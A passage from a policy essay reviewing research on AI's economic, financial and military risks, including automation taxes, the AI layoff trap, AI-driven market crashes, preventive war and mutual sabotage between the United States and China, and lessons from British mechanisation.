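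The case for the tax depends on governments being unable to pay the losers directly. If officials could identify everyone whose pay had fallen because of the technology, compensating them would be better than a tax. Lehr and Restrepo think identifying these people is too costly in practice, since pay can fall for many reasons. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, likewise favour a tax only until routine workers who can no longer switch occupation retire.

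Beraja and Zorzi (2023) reach the stronger conclusion that firms automate considerably faster than is best, even for a government that cares only about efficiency. Displaced workers need money early in the transition, when they cannot easily borrow, while firms automate for profits that come later. The argument would be much weaker if most displaced workers had savings or access to credit.

Lehr and Restrepo's argument for taxing AI can be tested by measuring how quickly people leave the occupations AI disrupts. They applied their model to Colombia, which cut its tariffs abruptly in 1990, and estimated that workers left the affected industries at 3% a year and that such a fast reform would have been right only if they had left at 20%. If people leave occupations disrupted by AI at close to 20% a year, there is little reason to tax AI for their sake.

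### When lost wages become lost sales

In none of these calculations does one person's unemployment cause another's. But a laid-off accountant stops eating out, and eventually the restaurant needs fewer waiters. Suppose each displaced worker still searching costs d further jobs a year through lost spending. The flow into unemployment becomes a × (1 − u) + d × u, and the formula becomes:

u = a / (a + f − d)

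If d is 0.2, an invented figure, every five unemployed workers cause one more job loss a year. When a is 0.01 and f is 1, displaced unemployment rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%. When a is 0.05 and f is 0.5, it rises from 9% to 14%. The same loss of spending does much more harm where people were already struggling to find work. As d approaches f, each unemployed worker causes another job loss about as fast as they find a job, and unemployment no longer settles at a tolerable level, which would be destabilising.

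But d can also be negative. Automation gives customers more money to spend if prices fall, or owners more if profits rise, and firms may spend heavily on data centres. If this adds more spending than displaced workers cut, so that d is −0.2, unemployment in the bad case falls from 9% to 7%. Falling demand therefore adds to unemployment mainly when job searches are long, benefits are low, and the gains go to people who save them or spend them abroad.

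*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate even if they foresee such a slump. Suppose a worker costs $100 and the AI that replaces them costs $30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of a displaced worker's lost income. Each replacement then saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. Every firm will therefore automate, regardless of what it expects the others to do.

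With these numbers, the ten firms would automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profits, unless they ran out of jobs to automate first. A monopolist would automate only the profit-maximising amount, because it would bear the whole $35 loss itself. Voluntary agreements would not help, since each firm would gain by breaking them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation equal to the loss it imposes on other firms would fully correct the excess. A universal basic income would raise living standards but would not change firms' incentive to automate.

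Their basic model is less alarming than the idea of a layoff trap suggests. Each firm produces the same amount however weak demand becomes, so lost spending reduces prices and profits but never causes a second round of layoffs. The model therefore explains why firms might automate too much but does not show why unemployment would spiral. It also holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when these assumptions are relaxed.

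One could test the model by checking whether industries with many small firms automate more than concentrated industries that face the same costs, but the comparison might not be very informative. Shoe factory workers spend very little of their pay on shoes, so even a shoe monopolist would lose few sales by replacing them. Workers spend half their income on an industry's products only if the "industry" is most of the economy, and almost every firm is small relative to that. This weakens the test but not the basic argument, since each firm would have even less reason to limit automation.

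A better test would track local spending after large layoffs. If nearby shops kept their sales and staff because benefits and other people's spending offset the lost wages, d would be close to zero.

### Revenue and leverage over the state

Governments also lose wage-tax revenue when wages fall. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, rates invented for illustration. If machines go from doing 61% of tasks to 82% before investment responds, as in Korinek and Suh's model, tax revenue falls by 7% even though output rises by 31%, and the share of revenue that comes from wages drops from 79% to 30%. If the change takes only a few years, a government with fixed debts and pension promises will be short of money just as more people need help.

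On paper, raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 17% would restore the old revenue, and raising it to 24% would let revenue grow in line with output. In practice, owners may move profits abroad, and a country that imports its AI could lose wages while the profits go to companies based elsewhere.

But a government that solved this problem would face another, because it would be rich without needing most of its citizens to work. Rulers have historically needed people to staff offices, fight wars and earn taxable incomes, so strikes, tax revolts and refusals to serve gave them a reason to grant schooling, public health and representation. If AI does the work, the argument goes, refusing to work is no longer much of a threat, and governments have less reason to heed the people who refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, includes a version of this argument.

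Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike would cause the government a loss of 100, and the government thinks a strike is 30% likely if it rejects a demand. Rejecting the demand has an expected loss of 30, so a concession that causes a loss of 20 is worth making. If machines keep nearly everything running and a strike would cause a loss of only 20, the expected loss from refusing is 6, and the government refuses. If there is also an election, and refusing adds an expected loss of 25 from lost votes, the total is 31 and the government gives in again.

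The argument assumes that governments listen to citizens mainly because they need their labour and taxes. But pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, and politicians in most democracies still court them because they vote. Courts can also protect people who have no economic power. And if the state taxes capital on everyone's behalf, citizens have a legal claim to a share of AI's output that does not depend on having a job.

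These replies are strong as long as elections and courts work, but both depend on people. A president who wants to ignore a court ruling needs officials to carry out the order and police to deal with the protests, and enough of them may refuse. The argument about leverage is therefore much more worrying if AI replaces soldiers, police and civil servants than if it replaces only accountants and designers. A capital tax does not remove the concern either, because a government that gets most of its revenue from a handful of AI companies has a strong reason to listen to them.

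Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, model the policies that workers would choose by majority vote as automation advances. The model is useful for studying what workers would want, but it cannot show whether they would still get it, because it assumes that the majority decides.

Citizens who expect to lose their leverage also have a reason to use it early. A government might offer a generous basic income today in return for calm, and both sides might gain. But citizens may doubt that it will keep paying once they can no longer punish it for stopping. This is a *commitment problem*, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that would benefit both. Citizens' doubt could bring on a political crisis while workers are still needed, and turn a slow loss of influence into a shock.

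Oil states are the nearest existing comparison, and their record is mixed. Several autocracies fund themselves with oil and tax their people lightly, while Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. The leverage argument would be weaker if governments that came to rely much less on wage taxes kept expanding rights and services as readily as before, especially if they had also automated much of their police and civil service.

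### How AI could calm markets and worsen crises

Lost wages can also hurt banks, since people without an income may stop repaying their loans. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) mention this possibility in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* but call it highly speculative for now. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. Most of the report covers a more direct danger, financial firms' own use of AI to decide what to buy, sell and lend.

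Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, give the clearest account of how AI could lead to a financial crisis. They observe that a bank tries to make money on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and tries to survive on the remaining day, when it hoards cash, sells risky assets and stops lending. They expect AI to change how fast firms switch from seeking profit to seeking survival, and how many of them switch together. They expect the root causes to stay the same: banks borrow heavily, rush for safe assets when frightened, and distrust one another because they cannot see one another's books.

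In a financial shock, each firm can either sell its assets or hold them. Suppose a fund can sell an asset now for 90. If it holds and the other funds do too, the price returns to 100. If it holds while they sell, it ends up with 40. If p is the probability that the others sell, holding is worth 100 − 60p on average, which is less than 90 when p exceeds one in six. The fund should then sell even if it is sure that the asset is sound.

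With these invented numbers, the same software could calm a market or crash it. After a small shock, p is low, and an AI system that recognises a temporary dip will hold or even buy, probably faster and more reliably than a nervous human trader, so ordinary price movements shrink. After a large shock, p passes one in six and the system sells at once, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Its sale raises p for everyone else. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect lower everyday volatility and more extreme crises, which might unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

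Funds that share a supplier will also tend to cross that threshold together, whereas funds with ten different analyses might put p anywhere from 5% to 30%, so those that sell can find buyers. Danielsson and Uthemann point to the small number of large financial data companies and to the cost of AI specialists, which means only the largest institutions can afford the best systems.

Speed can make a financial crisis worse, mainly by leaving no time for a rescue. Speed alone need not do so, since prices that fall in minutes can also recover in minutes. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic. An AI system might sell everything before its owner could answer a call from the central bank, even if the owner would have preferred to join a rescue.

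AI systems also have little data on financial crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. Firms do not announce how they will behave in the next crisis and probably do not know. An AI system may therefore be least reliable when its decisions matter most. It could pull out of a market during a shock that would have passed, or stay in and bankrupt the firm using it.

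Danielsson and Uthemann support their argument with no formal model or data, and they do not specify how large a shock has to be before AI stops calming a market and starts to destabilise it. Almost any event could therefore seem to confirm the argument afterwards, since a small fall could be attributed to the calming effect and a crash to the destabilising one. A fair test would compare markets with more and less AI trading. If the argument is right, markets with more AI trading should have smaller typical daily price changes, but their worst days should be worse relative to those changes. If the worst days were milder as well, Danielsson and Uthemann would be wrong that AI destabilises markets after large shocks, which is the most important part of their argument.

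They would like central banks to set up lending or buying programmes that start automatically. If the central bank in the example promised to buy the asset at 85, holding it through a run would yield 85 instead of 40, so the fund would sell only if p exceeded two-thirds. With a promise at 90, the fund would have no reason to run. If AI systems treat the promise as credible, the central bank may never have to buy anything. But if it sets the price badly, firms will take more risk at its expense.

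### Monoculture, speed and concentration

Cecchetti and colleagues cover more mechanisms, each in less detail. They list five sources of systemic risk in finance: banks that owe money sooner than they can collect it, shared exposure to the same losses, chains of debts between firms, services with few substitutes, and heavy borrowing. For each of eleven features of AI, they judge which of these sources it could make worse. In their view, the difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five, and concentration among AI suppliers and the uniformity of their models could each worsen four.

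Financial firms measured risk in similar ways before they used AI. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and Cecchetti and colleagues report that four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk software. AI could lead firms to act on risk in similar ways too. Ordinary stress tests, which trace debts between banks, may not reveal a flaw in a model that many banks use.

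Customers also depend on a few AI suppliers. If one fails, suffers a cyberattack or loses a lawsuit over its training data, they cannot quickly switch to another, because rival models are so expensive to build. Most suppliers are outside the EU and beyond the reach of financial regulators. Freely available models would reduce this dependence, but they would be even harder to oversee.

On speed, Cecchetti and colleagues are more cautious than Danielsson and Uthemann. They note that flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices plunge and rebound, have so far done limited damage. But they worry that AI could speed up the rest of the financial system too, so that a crash would spread beyond high-speed traders. In a spring 2023 survey, most EU banks neither used AI for the purposes it listed nor planned to do so soon, though Cecchetti and colleagues warned in 2025 that the survey was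 out of date.

The two works also disagree about how prepared regulators are. Danielsson and Uthemann consider the present framework inadequate and want authorities to run their own AI systems that can query those of private firms directly. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them, for example by making banks hold more cash against fast withdrawals and by making wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move. Part of the disagreement is over whether a crisis would still leave people time to make decisions. A circuit breaker creates that time in a stock market, but it does not help a bank whose lenders all cancel their credit lines in the same hour. Circuit breakers can even speed up selling, because traders who see prices nearing the threshold have a reason to sell before trading halts.

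The eleven-by-five grid lists possible dangers but does not predict how likely or severe they are. Cecchetti and colleagues say that a feature linked to two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one linked to four. Individual links in the grid can still be tested. For example, if model uniformity adds to risk, banks that use the same model should lend and trade more alike than other banks of similar size and business, especially under stress. To test this, regulators would have to know which models each bank uses, including any built into software it bought.

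## Models of war when power shifts quickly

The commitment problem is more dangerous between armed states than between a government and citizens who doubt that it will keep paying a basic income. Customers can sue a bank that breaks a promise, and a central bank can lend when a panic starts, but no court or central bank stands above the United States and China. If a state expects to become weaker and its rival to break a promise later, it can attack while it is still strong enough to win. This is called a *preventive war*.

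### Why states might fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys wealth, so two states can usually both do better by dividing what they dispute roughly according to their chances of winning. Suppose they dispute a province worth 100, the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would cost each side 10. On average, fighting is worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

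*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions, which makes war between rational states a puzzle. Fearon found essentially two solutions. States may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may agree on all the facts and still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

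*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains when distrust of a rising state's promises leads to war. To avoid war, a state that is weak but growing must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. Once the growing state is strong, it can get more by breaking the promise, and if the change in power is large and rapid enough, it "is certain to want to renege". The rival foresees this and fights before power shifts.

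A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a region, and each values income one period away at 0.9 of income today. The whole stream is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Either state can start a war, which costs each of them 0.5 once and gives the winner the prize for ever. For a state that would win with probability p:

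War = 10p − 0.5

The declining state would win today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 5.5 to it. From the next period on, its chance will be only q. The rising state can offer it the whole prize today, plus whatever it will still be able to extract later. If that is only what a later war would bring, then:

Peace = 1 + 0.9 × (10q − 0.5)

| Later chance of winning (q) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful deal | Result |
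|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 5.5 | 5.77 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Indifferent |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 2.35 | War |

The war in the last row leaves both states worse off than a lasting deal would. If the rising state could commit to giving its rival 56% of the prize permanently, the declining state would get 5.6 instead of the 5.5 it can expect from war, and the rising state would keep 4.4 instead of 3.5. But one period later the rising state could get 7.5 by fighting, so both states know it would not settle for 4.4.

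The speed of a decline in power matters more than its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in ten steps of 0.04, its rival could keep the peace at every step by conceding enough of the prize. The rival would have to give up 91% of the prize in the first period, falling to 55% in the tenth. The declining state would end up just as weak as after a sudden fall, but it would never gain by fighting.

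The assumption that the declining state later gets only its war value is harsh, because it gives the rising state everything the two save by not fighting. Splitting that saving equally would make little difference in the last row, where peace would be worth 2.8 to the declining state, still about half as much as war. Other assumptions matter more: each state loses only a twentieth of the prize by fighting, war settles the matter forever, both states know all the numbers, and the rising state cannot choose to rise more slowly. Much of the disagreement about AI and war is about whether these assumptions would hold.

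### Who would attack

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the years before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines three scenarios in which a state might attack during a race to AGI.

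Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in a framework for preventive attack. A leader would weigh the kind of power shift that is coming, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that these will arrive rapidly, and that whoever gets them first will keep them.

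The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps Burdette and Demelash's more surprising finding, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The bargaining model helps explain this, because a leader about to lose its lead is also a declining state. Suppose AGI has raised the leader's chance of winning a war to 0.9, and the chance will drop back to 0.6 once its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 8.5 to the leader, and peace is worth 5.95. A state without AGI may have just as much to lose, but it would have to attack a rival that may already be stronger, over a technology that may never work. The state with the monopoly knows the technology works and may fear retaliation less.

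The framework identifies dangerous combinations of beliefs and costs, but "low" is a judgement about them rather than a measured frequency. The framework does show why slow diffusion matters. If an army needs a decade to turn a better model into better weapons, the balance of power shifts gradually and the weaker side has time to respond. Hacking is the most likely exception, because an intelligence agency could use a model soon after its developers finished training it.

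Clark points out that people who think AI will be extremely powerful want to tell governments so, but a government that believes them has more reason to attack.

### Mutual sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither did. These payoffs are invented and list the American one first:

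| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States raises its own payoff by 1 if it sabotages China's AI programme, and China has the same incentive. Both therefore sabotage and receive 2 each, instead of the 3 each would receive if neither did. In Root's one-shot game, too, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium: neither country would gain by changing its policy alone.

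Repeating such a game often makes cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other for cheating in later rounds. With the payoffs above, a country that cheats gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so it should cooperate if it values the next round at more than half of this one. Root nevertheless finds that repetition, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation could fail, for example, if a breakthrough settled the contest for good, because the victim could then no longer punish the cheat.

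Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues unintended goals. Suppose any sabotage adds a shared risk that lowers each country's payoff by 2 on average. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2, while cooperating yields 3, so mutual cooperation is stable. But a country that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging (0 instead of −1), so mutual sabotage is also stable, and cooperation is possible but not certain.

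*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result by modelling a different choice. Two countries decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

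In the basic game, exactly one country will develop AGI and both countries see its benefits and risks in the same way, but real governments may disagree about them. If American officials think AGI could escape control while Chinese officials think it is an ordinary industrial technology, the two governments will assign different payoffs to the same outcomes. The models show which beliefs lead to sabotage, but finding out what leaders believe requires separate evidence.

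### Deterrence by sabotage, and riding it out

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage can create stability. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which states sabotage the AI projects of any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The sabotage ranges from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this response, none should make such a bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

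MAIM would change the assumption that the rising state cannot slow its rise. If China could reliably stop an American sprint to superintelligence, the United States would gain nothing by starting one, power would not shift suddenly, and China would have no reason to go to war. Sabotage is also tempting because it can take few resources. In the bargaining example, preventing the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the declining state's prospects in the next period from 1.5 to 5.5, a gain worth 3.6 today. Even an operation with a 10% chance of success would be worthwhile if its expected losses, including those from retaliation, stayed below 0.36.

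*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a descriptive version of MAIM from a normative one. In the descriptive version, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage it to avoid losing its power and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. In the normative version, the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and people should try to bring this about. The recommendation could be unwise even if the descriptive claim is true, for example if a few misread signals were enough to start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

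Mazarr takes a similar view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither could know when to strike, because progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold and intelligence about it would be unreliable. A state that feared sabotage might also race faster to become too strong to attack.

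Mazarr's best objection is that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM requires each side to stay able and ready to strike first. His point about hundreds of targets is weaker, since it applies to missiles much more than to a hacker who corrupts one important training run. But such a covert attack would be hard to use as a deterrent, because the victim might mistake it for a software fault.

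Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" instead. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and invest heavily in withstanding attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven advances. If so, the situation resembles the ten small steps in the bargaining example, and deals remain possible throughout. An abrupt breakthrough would make his proposal much harder to sustain, because a state that suddenly became stronger might break its promise.

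Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the American AI industry hard to cripple and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can survive the transition however it turns out. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

The bargaining model suggests why both halves matter. Suppose the rising state hardens its data centres and armed forces, which cuts the declining state's present chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. Fighting is then worth 2.5 to the declining state and peace 2.35, so it still attacks. If it also builds defences that keep its later chance at 0.25, peace is worth 2.8 and it does not attack. If it built those defences but its rival did not harden, it would still attack. Rideout would therefore be most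 stabilising if China adopted something like it too, and an American government would have to accept, or even welcome, better Chinese defences.

### Ambiguity, speed, nuclear weapons and belief

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, on whether a race to AGI would make war more likely. The papers give different accounts of what the danger is.

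Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because nobody knows how close anyone else is. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. States that cannot tell what a rival is doing tend to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. Kreps would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly, provided that governments can track its progress through published test results and computing power in use. She also expects AGI to help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Rival states could build their own simulations and test them under shared rules without revealing secrets.

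Openness is a good remedy for wars that begin with bluffing and misjudgement, but it does not solve the commitment problem. Both states in the worked example have complete information and still fight. Openness would calm a government that had overestimated its rival, but it could also give a government that really was falling behind proof that it should act soon. Kreps also accepts that an open state may lose out to one that stays secretive. Her proposal depends on openness at least as much as on speed, and a race gives both sides reasons to hide their capabilities.

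Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. The time outsiders had to test a new model before its release had also shrunk, from many months in some cases to a few days or weeks. This is good evidence about companies, but it applies less directly to armed forces. Commanders have their own reasons to distrust an unreliable weapon, though they may also face greater pressure to keep up.

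He adds that the Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build trust between their armed forces, but still set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. The balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

Part of this dispute is about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index are still well below that level, but they have risen too quickly to fit easily with a slow timeline. If Brundage is closer to right, governments have little time to build the openness that Kreps wants.

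Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, with inspections and penalties for countries that refuse to comply. Inspectors could start with the large computing clusters that advanced AI requires, because these are expensive and hard to hide. Verification would address the source of the commitment problem by making a promise to slow down believable. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe explain that this would be difficult because civilian and military AI can be almost identical. An inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would also expose commercial and military secrets.

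Fearon, who set out the bargaining puzzle three decades earlier, doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states far enough to matter. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore prevail if it cares more about the outcome.

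To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The enemy could respond with decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its movements at random. It could move missile submarines into a large lake, out of reach of foreign navies. It could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the AGI state in advance.

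If Fearon is right, two numbers in the bargaining example are badly wrong for nuclear powers, because the declining state's position on vital matters does not collapse and war costs much more than 0.5. Suppose an attack carried a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation that cost the attacker 100, ten times the value of the whole prize. The value of fighting now would fall from 5.5 to 0.5, less than the declining state would get from holding the prize for a single period.

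This is a strong argument against the fear that one country could use AGI to conquer another nuclear power, but it does not rule out other conflicts. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its enemy does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If AI made present nuclear forces less secure, governments' efforts to protect them could themselves be dangerous, especially in a crisis. Nuclear weapons may also do little to deter sabotage, because nuclear retaliation for a damaged data centre is implausible. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AI to make biological weapons or to spread distrust.

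His reasoning can keep the peace only if leaders accept it. Mueller, who also helped to write the Rideout strategy, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than what it can do. Suppose the declining state in the example believes that its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 with probability b and otherwise stay at 0.6. Peace is then worth 5.95 − 3.6b, so the state fights if b is greater than one in eight. It could therefore start a war over a breakthrough it thinks is unlikely. The threshold is this low only because war in the example does so little damage, and a realistic risk of nuclear retaliation would make it much higher.

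Mueller does not conclude that war is likely. A leader with a motive to attack must still decide that attacking is a good idea, and the harm from a war between great powers is obvious. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal what it can, and put the technology to use faster. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. As long as Chinese leaders agree, b is probably small.

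A government can discourage preventive attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, by threatening to retaliate, or by making peace more attractive. Mueller would combine these methods but warns that they can conflict. For instance, a country cannot harden its data centres as much as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Threats work poorly against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous, so the ability to trace attacks is especially valuable. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power. The US government has limited control over this, because American AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate to impress investors.

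### Escalation that nobody chose

The bargaining model assumes that a leader weighs war against peace and decides. Brundage describes a "flash war" that could begin without that deliberation, by analogy with the 2010 stock market flash crash. One side's automated system reacts to a supposed threat, the other side's system reacts to that, and serious fighting begins before any leader understands what has happened. People who are formally in charge could still contribute by approving whatever an AI system recommends, because they have no time to question it.

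Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But in past crises leaders had at least some time to talk, check reports and change their minds. If AI removed that time, the historical record would be a less reliable guide to future crises. It would still be relevant in one respect, because leaders who know that accidents are possible can refuse to automate the most dangerous decisions.

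When leaders have less time to decide, fewer false alarms are caught. If every five minutes of checking exposes half of the remaining false alarms, one in sixteen survives after twenty minutes, but half survive after five. Cutting the time from twenty minutes to five would therefore make leaders eight times as likely to face a decision based on a false alarm. If AI also let analysts check four times as fast, the risk would not change. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether armed forces put as much effort into speeding up their checks as into speeding up their weapons. Researchers can study how people respond in war games such as Breakwater, and they have also put language models in charge of simulated crises.

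Governments have been most cautious about AI in nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* therefore expects that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. The Pentagon also says it supports human control. Yet Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Futurism, knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to add AI to nuclear command and communication systems. A rule that a human must give the order offers little protection if that person has three minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system has selected.

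Policy on other autonomous weapons is less settled. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding, and Russia has resisted making it so. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

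Such rules could reduce the risk of a flash war by requiring enough time for human judgement. They would do much less about preventive war, since a state that fears its rival's next breakthrough may attack with weapons that people control. Enforcement would also be difficult. A software update might be enough to let a drone choose its own targets, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that autonomous attack drones already look much like peaceful ones. They suggest requiring military systems to use distinct hardware or safety protocols, which inspectors could check without reading the code.

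## What earlier shocks suggest

Economists and historians have measured how long displaced workers took to recover from earlier shocks, and how far panics spread. Four cases, which differ greatly in speed, are especially useful for thinking about AI: the mechanisation of British industry, the surge of Chinese exports after 2000, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

### British mechanisation

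*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment. He argues that new machines made capital more valuable and raised profits, which owners reinvested, and that wages caught up once there was enough capital.

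Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes most of this. Using newer data, he finds that output per worker was only 16% higher in 1820 than in 1770, and real wages 12% higher, so there was little growth for owners to keep. Profits did take a growing share of national income in his figures, but that share came from landlords rather than workers. He adds that such fast population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. If Allen is right, technology can enrich a country for two generations before most workers benefit. Crafts's figures suggest instead that the technology was slow to raise output, which would make the period a poor guide to AI.

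Averages also hide the people who lost most. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, but displaced spinners soon found other work because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. The weekly pay of handloom weavers, however, fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The number of handloom weavers still rose from 184,000 to 240,000, because the new factories needed few of them and no other industry was booming. Workers had no legal right to bargain together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote.

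The power loom probably explains only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers, yet average pay in the cotton industry had already dropped by a quarter by 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers attracted by the boom may have pushed pay down before the machines did. The number of power looms then rose to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, and handloom weavers' pay kept falling.

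In the countryside, machines contributed to violence. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 the Swing riots, named after a mythical leader called Captain Swing, broke out in Kent, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed across 45 counties.

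Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in the rest. This difference alone doesn't show that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or bought more in places that were troubled for other reasons.

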